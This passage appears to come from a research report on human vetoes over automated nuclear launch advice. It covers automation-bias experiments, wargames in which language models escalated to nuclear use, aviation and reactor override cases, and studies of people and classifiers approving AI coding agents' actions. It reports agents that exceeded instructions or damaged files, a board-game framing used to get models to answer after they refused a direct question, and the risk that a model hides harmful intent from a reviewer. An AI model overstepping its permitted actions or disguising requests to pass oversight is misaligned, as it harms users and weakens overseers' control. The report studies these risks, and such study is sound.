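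People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly, but these are self-reports, and people do not always notice what has influenced them. If people do trust machines more on facts than on morals, a president might reject a computer's advice on whether to retaliate but still accept its warning that an attack was under way. The false alarms at warning centres all involved warnings of this kind.

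### When people reject good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked volunteers to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. The volunteers then chose whether to rely on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them, and they were more forgiving of their own mistakes.

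A warning officer who has lived through several false alarms might dismiss a real one. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) starts from earlier findings that false alarms mainly reduce compliance (acting when an alarm sounds), while misses mainly reduce reliance (carrying on while it is silent). It is unclear whether this happens because people lose trust or simply because they find one kind of error easier to notice.

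Most alarms in a nuclear force are false, so it is partly desirable for officers to comply with them less readily. This becomes dangerous if an officer stops examining alarms at all.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in about 44% of trials and civilians in about 45%, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. These figures seem to include people who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it, so they may not be strong evidence of aversion to AI. Only about half of the AI's advice was correct, so 44% of all trials would be nearly 90% of the trials with correct advice. Most of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably agreed with the AI from the start.

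They also describe the Vincennes as a case of aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the identification. According to the Pentagon's investigation, however, Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew misread it or never looked. Misreading or overlooking data is different from distrusting the machine that supplies it, and would need a different remedy.

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

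These results cast doubt on the assumption that a human check can only improve a machine's decisions. They don't settle whether to keep a human veto over launches, because the experiments mostly counted all errors equally, and a mistaken launch may be far worse than a veto of a warranted one. They do support giving the veto holder information that the machine lacks.

### Which remedies work

Many obvious remedies do little. Skitka told some students that they must verify every instruction, and they still obeyed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong ones. Students with ordinary training obeyed 3.84, but the difference was not statistically significant. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect.

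Teaching students about automation bias worked better. Skitka explained to one group how people over-rely on machines and how to avoid both kinds of error. These students still obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), but that was about a third fewer than students with ordinary training obeyed. The lesson added no time to each decision except what the students spent checking. Checking an instruction is easier than watching for events nobody has announced, and the students missed as many of those events as everyone else.

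In a 2021 study led by Gagan Bansal, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made people question the advice and check it independently. An explanation based on the same faulty data as the recommendation can hide an error because it will sound consistent.

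Showing people the machine's confidence can help if the figure is accurate and is updated as conditions change. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested pilots with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence updated continuously had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse a response that was not working. Vaccaro and colleagues, however, found no significant overall benefit from either confidence displays or explanations. In nuclear warning, it is also hard to know whether the displayed confidence is accurate, because there are no real attacks to test it against.

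Forcing people to think before they see the advice has shown more promise. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with a task about healthy meals. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance compared with adding explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that consults its operators might well choose a less effective one.

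In Holbrook's experiments, every volunteer recorded an answer before hearing from the robot, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. No comparison group heard the robot first, so answering first may have helped a little. But an initial judgement seems to offer weak protection if the person cannot check it again. Deciding first would probably work better for an officer who starts by reading the raw satellite and radar data and can return to them afterwards.

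There seems to be enough time for an independent reading of the sensors in nuclear warning, though not for every air-defence crew. Kahn's participants made their first judgement in ten seconds or less. Even a 30-second reading would use only about 7% of the seven minutes that Blair allows for a president's deliberation, and warning staff could do it before the president joined the call. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, so 30 seconds would have taken half of it.

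The most direct remedy is to let people see the machine fail during training. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw the aid fail during training, while others only heard that it might. Students who had seen it fail checked more of the relevant information before accepting its later diagnoses. They still did not check everything, and some students followed a wrong diagnosis.

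Planted faults are harder to use in a warning centre. On live equipment, they could cause the accident they are meant to prevent, as in 1979, when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's working screens. A separate simulator avoids this risk, but crews then know that no real missiles are coming. If nearly every practice alarm is a planted fault, crews may also learn to dismiss alarms without checking them, so some exercises must include a simulated attack that the machine detects correctly.

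## Wargames, simulations and surveys of nuclear decisions

Researchers cannot test a president with a real nuclear attack, so they put people in a simulated bunker, have teams play through a crisis, ask the public what it would support, or have language models act as national leaders. Most of these studies deal directly with using nuclear weapons, unlike the experiments on tired soldiers and busy students. But the human participants know that nobody will die as a result of their choices.

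### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, built the Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation in which the player plays the American president. An alarm sounds, an officer leads the president to a secure room, and a clock starts counting down from 15 minutes (D'Agostino, 2022, *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons*). The player can choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes, and it deliberately leaves unclear what happens next.

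Weiner and Kütt collected data from September to December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which worked with them. Kütt told the Guardian, in a report ISPR reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, that most players escalated by choosing one of the three responses they were offered, and that very few declined to respond. Weiner added that players wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway.

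These players had about twice the seven minutes a real president would have to deliberate in Blair's timeline, and most of them still struck back. More time alone may therefore do little to restrain players who can't use it to find out whether the attack is real.

The list of options may have mattered more than the time pressure. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* reports that many people choose "no launch" when it is listed, but that when it isn't, most choose some form of retaliation, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. A real president can decline by giving no order, but the book in the nuclear football contains strike options. Someone who sees three strikes and a running clock could easily conclude that he has to pick one when nothing on the page says that "no launch" is the default.

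Weiner and Kütt say that their results, from one experiment and two controlled observations, cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally with missiles on the way. That seems plausible, although a student in a headset has had none of a president's briefings and has no trusted adviser in the room. Weiner and Kütt also took the simulation to Congress, where more than 30 senior staff members played it, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. In *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) released transcripts of the simulation sessions and the interviews afterwards, which other researchers can use to check how players reached their decisions.

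The simulation cannot show how well people tell a false alarm from a real one. A player who declines to strike would presumably also decline in a real attack if the screens looked the same. The two shares in the earlier condition, false launches stopped and warranted launches blocked, would then be equal.

### Wargames about hacked command systems

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a wargame in which 580 players worked through a crisis where nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might be open to cyberattack. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's NC3, some had a weakness in their own, some had both, and some had neither. According to the Hoover Institution, where project leader Jacquelyn Schneider works, she developed the game because surveys and interviews are a poor way to study rare catastrophes. She ran about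 a hundred games in two years, with players who included business and technology executives.

Schneider and colleagues used wargames to test three ideas. A team unsure whether its weapons still worked might strike first, or it might become more careful. A team certain that its cyber weapon would work might attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. The researchers found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to strike first. They saw more danger in overconfidence about cyber weapons and, to a lesser extent, in vulnerable teams turning to pre-delegation or automation.

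That last result bears directly on the veto because a team that doubts its orders will get through has a sensible reason to hand out launch authority in advance, or to let a machine send the orders. The players could calmly give up a later human check, before any alarm, because they feared losing the ability to retaliate.

The design was "quasi-experimental", so some of the differences between teams may reflect who was playing. The games also can't show how far down the ranks a real government would delegate. In a later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) writes that theories about when cyber operations make nuclear war more likely still contradict one another.

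### What the public says it would support

In 2017 Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published a survey that asked Americans whether they would use a nuclear weapon to save 20,000 American troops in an imaginary war with Iran. According to Scientific American, around 56% approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians, and 48% still approved of one that would kill two million.

About 59% said they would support a president who decided to strike, whichever death toll they had read about. In the version with two million deaths, at least a tenth of respondents would therefore have backed a decision they did not prefer. If officers felt the same deference, some would carry out a strike they thought was wrong. But the survey asked civilians about approving a strike, so it is weak evidence of whether a launch officer would refuse an order.

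Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) surveyed British members of Parliament and the public about nuclear threats in an imaginary crisis. They found that a threat backed by an automated launch system can be more credible because it leaves people less control. This is some evidence for Schelling's point about giving up the freedom to back down. The survey doesn't show that respondents trusted the system to recognise an attack correctly, and they may have found it frightening because it could get this wrong.

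### What players without real fear can show

The share of players who launch in a game is a poor estimate of what leaders would do. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Vaddi points out that whether players launch depends on what the designers want to test. To study how countries could make peace after a nuclear strike, for example, they need somebody in the game to launch one. He adds that "some people just like to pretend to use nukes".

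Players may also be calmer than a real leader would be, which could bias the results the other way. They aren't grieving or enraged, and nobody has told them that their families are in a target city. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Comparisons between groups in the same game are more trustworthy. If only one group sees "no launch" on its list of options, both groups still know that the deaths are imaginary, so that knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole difference between their choices. Games can therefore show which arrangements encourage restraint and what information people ask for, but not how many officers would refuse to fire if they believed that missiles were about to land on them.

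### Early games between language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can play through the same crisis many times at little cost. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five of them, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarise the results. Most models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use.

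The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. They also failed to reflect differences between the characters they were supposed to play. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no direct evidence about nuclear use.

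These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a reason to test later models and as an early warning that small changes to a scenario can change what a model does.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

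On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw only descriptions of the options, not the numbers the program used to score them. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally escalating further.

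Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure probably overstates use, because it seems to count every action above a certain point on the scale, including two kinds of threat to launch an all-out strike. But he mentions only three cases of a side making such a threat before either had used a nuclear weapon, so nuclear use probably still occurred in most games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme.

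GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It never beat another model without a deadline, but won 75% of the games that had one. This is worrying because any launch decision under attack has a deadline. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, since he gave deadlines only to certain crises.

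Payne also described those crises in strong language. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, he wrote in the prompt that hesitation would lead to "total annihilation" and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". Taken at face value, the prompt gave the model little reason to wait. The model could not question the intelligence, telephone the other side or check a second sensor, which is how people exposed the false alarms at NORAD.

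The scoring also favoured escalation. A model that made a concession would usually lose territory to a more aggressive opponent. Threats of an all-out strike gained their full value only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne finds it remarkable and somewhat alarming that no model chose any of the eight options for concession or surrender. The rules explain at least part of this, although a human leader who expected millions of deaths might have accepted the loss of territory.

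Nuclear threats usually failed in these games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. These results are a reason to doubt an AI adviser's recommendation to end a crisis with a nuclear threat, at least against an opponent that reasons as these models did.

### How prompts and payoffs change the launch rate

An even simpler game produced much higher launch rates. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country on the last move of a contest for resources. The country had nuclear weapons and its enemy had none, so nobody could retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win, did not mention civilians, and made a launch guarantee victory. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models had refused to answer a direct question about launching.

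GPT-5.2 launched in every English run, even when its side was going to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of English runs when it was losing and in none when it was level or ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs when it was ahead, and in none when Touchent gave it the same prompt in Japanese.

The language Sonnet reasoned in seems to have mattered more than the language of the prompt. Given the same English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral costs that were not in the prompt. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons carries stronger associations with their victims, but can't inspect the training data to check.

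Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios written by international relations experts. Each scenario had five options: not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. They varied which country the model advised, asked every question five times, and used no score. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8–22%.

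GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What the set-up rewarded | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader of a nuclear power | Out-escalating the opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Leader of a nuclear power | The same, plus holding more territory at the deadline | 100% of games, apparently counting the gravest threats |
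| Touchent, in English | Adviser against an unarmed enemy | Launching, which guaranteed victory | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser choosing from five options | Nothing | Under 2% of answers |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it one. A figure such as "95% of games" depends as much on the rules as on the models.

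The simulations described here don't establish McGuire's claim in the ChinaTalk discussion that AI is much more prone than people to use nuclear weapons in wargames. Only one of them compared models directly with people, and it had no nuclear options. Most people in the Nuclear Biscuit also chose to strike, although they were responding to an apparent attack.

### From a model's game to a working adviser

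A model that plays a president has a different job from software that filters radar data or drafts options for one. It may also behave differently when asked to forecast events. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), researchers asked models about a real conflict involving Iran. The models generally considered a nuclear detonation highly unlikely but nuclear threats plausible. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had launched readily in Touchent's English board game when it was level or losing.

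Jensen and colleagues warn that a system in actual use has its own instructions, documents and tools, so its buyers would have to test that exact configuration. Their study left out some of the most useful responses to a real alarm, such as asking for more information or contacting the other side. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them.

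Inconsistent answers are more likely to carry over to a real adviser. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it chose a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. Models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The two countries' actual policies may explain some of that difference, but they can't explain why answers varied between identical attempts. An officer who asked only once would not see that variation.

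An officer could ask a model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a reason to distrust the advice. Agreement would be much weaker evidence that the advice was good, because the answers come from the same training and input, and the same error could affect all of them. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

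None of these simulations tested a veto, because the models chose actions for a country and nobody had the job of stopping them. To learn how a model's advice affects a human veto, researchers would have to give the advice to trained officers, make some of it wrong, and count how often the officers rejected it. The experiments on automation bias did this with aircraft silhouettes and flight instruments, but most studies of language models in nuclear crises have not included an officer.

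## Override authority in aviation, reactors, rocketry and AI agents

Aviation, nuclear power and rocketry provide evidence, which wargames cannot, of what people do when a real machine may be wrong and lives are at stake. People in these fields have overruled automation many times, or failed to, and investigators could usually work out afterwards whether the person or the machine was right. AI agents that ask permission before acting add a much larger record, though mostly of trivial decisions. In several of these fields, engineers have given the machine final authority, often for good reasons.

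### Collision warnings and the F-16

Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate by radio to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner were converging at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed them to climb and the 757's crew to descend. According to *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

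One of the Tupolev's pilots noticed the contradiction and said, "It says 'climb'." Another answered, "He is guiding us down." They trusted the controller over TCAS, although his information was worse. He was working two screens with his main telephone line and conflict warning out of service, and did not know what TCAS instructions either crew had received. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that he gave his first instruction 44 seconds before the collision and should have given one at least 90 seconds before.

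The German investigators also criticised international rules for being ambiguous about how pilots should react to TCAS warnings, as FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports. Under the current rules, pilots are to follow TCAS over the controller. A clear rule was needed because the danger arose only when one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have separated if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev would probably have passed about 1,000 feet below the 757 if both had ignored it.

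Unlike TCAS, which leaves the flying to the pilot, the F-16 fighter's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) takes the controls. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, and if a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, and Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a case in which an F-16 would have hit the ground from 17,000 feet in about 15 seconds. Most pilots stay incapacitated for longer than that. An unconscious pilot can't approve a recovery, so Auto GCAS acts without approval, though Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it.

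The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In earlier tests, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. The tests show that the manoeuvre worked, but neither they nor the laboratory's count of saves shows how often the system pulls up unnecessarily in ordinary flying.

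The designers worried about false activations because pilots who experienced too many would have switched the system off. They therefore designed it to activate only at the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They also ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing crashes. A needless pull-up could still be dangerous in close formation or in combat, but it usually just surprises the pilot and takes a few seconds.

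### Three Mile Island and the grace period

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators cut their flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, according to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*. Water no longer covered much of the core, which suffered severe damage. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

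The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was high, and they had learned to fear filling the system completely with water. The gauge was probably correct, but a high level there didn't mean that the core had enough water. They should have inferred the leak from the falling pressure at a steady temperature, but they took more than four hours to recognise their mistake. A panel light also misled them. It showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but they took it to mean that the valve had closed.

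The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but did not think this was the fundamental cause. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in 1977, at low power and without damaging the core, but nobody passed the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

Reactor rules now often require a grace period, during which the plant must stay safe without action by its staff. German rules set it at 30 minutes. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor can cool its core for 72 hours, using mainly gravity and natural circulation. The reasoning is that people diagnose faults badly in the first minutes, when many alarms sound at once, and do better with time to think. A president facing launch on warning would have to decide within minutes, without that time.

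A grace period protects against operators failing to act, but not against their doing the wrong thing. No one at Three Mile Island had needed to touch the emergency pumps. After the accident, American regulators told operators to keep these pumps running until temperature and pressure readings showed that the water was safely below boiling. Operators could still override the automatic system, but only after checking those readings.

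### Crews who corrected the machine

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings of the wing's angle to the airflow. The flight computers responded as if the aircraft were close to stalling and twice pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured, but the pilots regained control and landed at a nearby airfield.

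In November 2014 two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, because it disagreed with the other two. Voting between the sensors made this common-cause error worse. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by hand. They later switched off part of the air-data system so that the computers would stop intervening.

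Both crews could feel the aircraft drop and see their altitude falling, which was evidence that did not depend on the faulty sensors, and they had enough height to recover. As with the shoot-downs, accident reports leave out most successes, since crews presumably correct many smaller faults that are never investigated.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could also override its automation, but 346 people died in two crashes. A program called MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s by moving the tail to lower the nose in certain conditions. It relied on a single angle sensor, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots could stop it with two switches that cut power to the tail's electric motor, part of a procedure that Boeing expected every 737 pilot to know. But before the first crash, the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

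On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew met this fault over Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had time to think and helped them, and they used the switches and reached Jakarta. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and met the same fault. They had the same authority to use the switches, but no third pilot to help. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times without using the switches, then handed over the controls. The aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people aboard.

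On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew did use the switches, four months after Boeing had told airlines about the procedure. With the motor off, they had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but at their speed the force of the air made the wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. Critics have blamed the crew for leaving the engines near take-off power, which added to the speed, but the crew were also dealing with several contradictory warnings.

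Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS failure within about four seconds. A 2020 investigation by the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they detect a problem, and can't overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. These changes make the pilot's veto less urgent and easier to use.

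### Destroying a rocket in flight

For decades, a range safety officer watched each American rocket's track on a screen and could destroy the rocket by radio if it strayed towards people. The officer had little room for judgement in using this veto, because specialists had set the limits and rules before launch.

That made the job easy to automate. In February 2017 SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 that relied mainly on an autonomous system to destroy it if it went off course. Computers aboard the rocket compare its position with the preset limits and fire the explosives if it crosses them. They react faster than an officer and do not need ground radar or a radio link.

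Three months later, safety officials using the older method destroyed Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket over the Pacific after they lost its data. The company later reported that the rocket had been flying normally and that a contractor had set up ground equipment wrongly. An automatic onboard system would probably have spared the rocket. But automatic systems can also fail to destroy a vehicle promptly. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, its automatic system fired the charges, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up.

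Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for an American "dead hand" also has people write the rules in advance and a machine apply them. But an automatic retaliation launched by mistake would start a nuclear war, whereas a range safety system that acts by mistake destroys an expensive rocket, usually over an area already cleared of people.

### AI agents that ask permission

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at first asked users to approve many consequential steps. Users accepted 93% of requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

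A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The gap in Claude Code users' rejection rates is more informative, since they reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

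Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command, which the experimenters substituted for one request in each session. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The overlap between the commands that people miss and those the classifier misses may matter more for a veto. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding the human check to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused 13.6% of all commands, so if the two checks had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116, which is slightly better.

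Anthropic sells the product and has a reason to want fewer interruptions. Its testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with no code of their own to lose. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wants more independent evidence about the company's security claims. Players who were looking for threats in a browser game, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, caught about two-thirds of them. The game was not a controlled study, but the contrast suggests that Anthropic's testers missed so much partly because they weren't expecting danger.

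*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code from the same projects fell over the period. The AI code may have improved, in which case some of the extra trust was reasonable.

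More effort does not always help people catch an AI agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's work but never produced the evidence that would have exposed its hidden defects. They were about as confident on the tasks where they missed defects as on the others.

Better information seems to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an AI agent's requests. Some requests looked harmless but would have completed something the user had forbidden, such as sending a permitted recipient a file built from private data.

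| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, linked to show the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from organising those facts was too small to be certain with 20 volunteers in each group. People stopped far more unsafe requests, but they also refused more legitimate ones and took about twice as long. A crew under attack might not have that much time.

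Deciding in advance was less successful. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task. Those asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these attempts, and those who saw only the actions a model referred to them blocked 53.9%. A third group set their own rules beforehand and blocked about 40%, mainly because they usually chose "ask me" and then said yes when asked.

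### What developers changed

AI agents have sometimes taken damaging actions that nobody authorised. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users who tired of frequent approval requests removed this protection by giving the agent full access or writing rules that let almost any program run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links failures of user review to 105 of 290 reports of damaged files. Of those 105, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved requests that did not make clear what the command would do.

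Developers responded by asking people for approval less often. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code, a closed area where the agent can work without asking permission, and reported 84% fewer permission requests in its own use. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced in March that a classifier could take over the remaining approvals. OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April. In August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

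In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions by its agent, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and asked the user in three. Previously, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, and would probably have given each much less attention than if there were only three.

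Experienced users of AI agents had already shifted from approving each action (being "in the loop") toward monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so many were evidently still paying attention.

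Automatic checks also miss some dangerous actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In most of these misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warns that the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Trębacz and colleagues also caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. A person's approval may still be worth the interruption for irreversible actions, which Anthropic puts at 0.8% of those it sampled.

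### When the machine should have the last word

| System | Time to decide | Cost if the machine acts wrongly | Cost if a person wrongly stops it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS | Under a minute | A needless climb or descent | A mid-air collision |
| Auto GCAS | Seconds | A needless pull-up | A crash |
| Emergency reactor cooling | Minutes to hours | Too much water, and perhaps damaged equipment | A damaged core |
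| MCAS | Seconds to minutes | A crash | Slightly different handling |
| Automatic range safety | Seconds | A lost rocket | Debris falling on people |
| Coding agent | As long as the user likes | Usually a mistake he can undo | A delay |
| Automatic nuclear launch | Minutes | A nuclear war | Delayed or lost retaliation |

Most of the machines that justifiably have final authority act to prevent harm, and their mistakes do little damage compared with the accidents they prevent. MCAS is the exception among the aircraft systems. Its designers considered it a minor aid, but its mistakes could destroy the aircraft, and blocking it did very little harm. The mistakes of an automatic nuclear launch system would be far worse, though blocking it could also do serious harm.

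A machine can also act more safely when engineers know in advance which state is safe. An F-16 is nearly always safer climbing away from the ground, and a reactor is safer with its core under water. In a nuclear alarm, holding fire comes closest to a safe state, provided that some forces and leaders would survive, while nobody can predict the state that a launch would lead to.

Sensor quality matters as much as speed. Auto GCAS relies on a map of fixed terrain, and engineers could test it by flying at real mountains. MCAS reacted quickly to false readings from one sensor, and its speed made the error harder to correct. Nuclear warning systems lack such realistic tests, and an enemy may try to fool them. A shortage of time therefore justifies giving a machine authority only if its data are good and its mistakes are tolerable.

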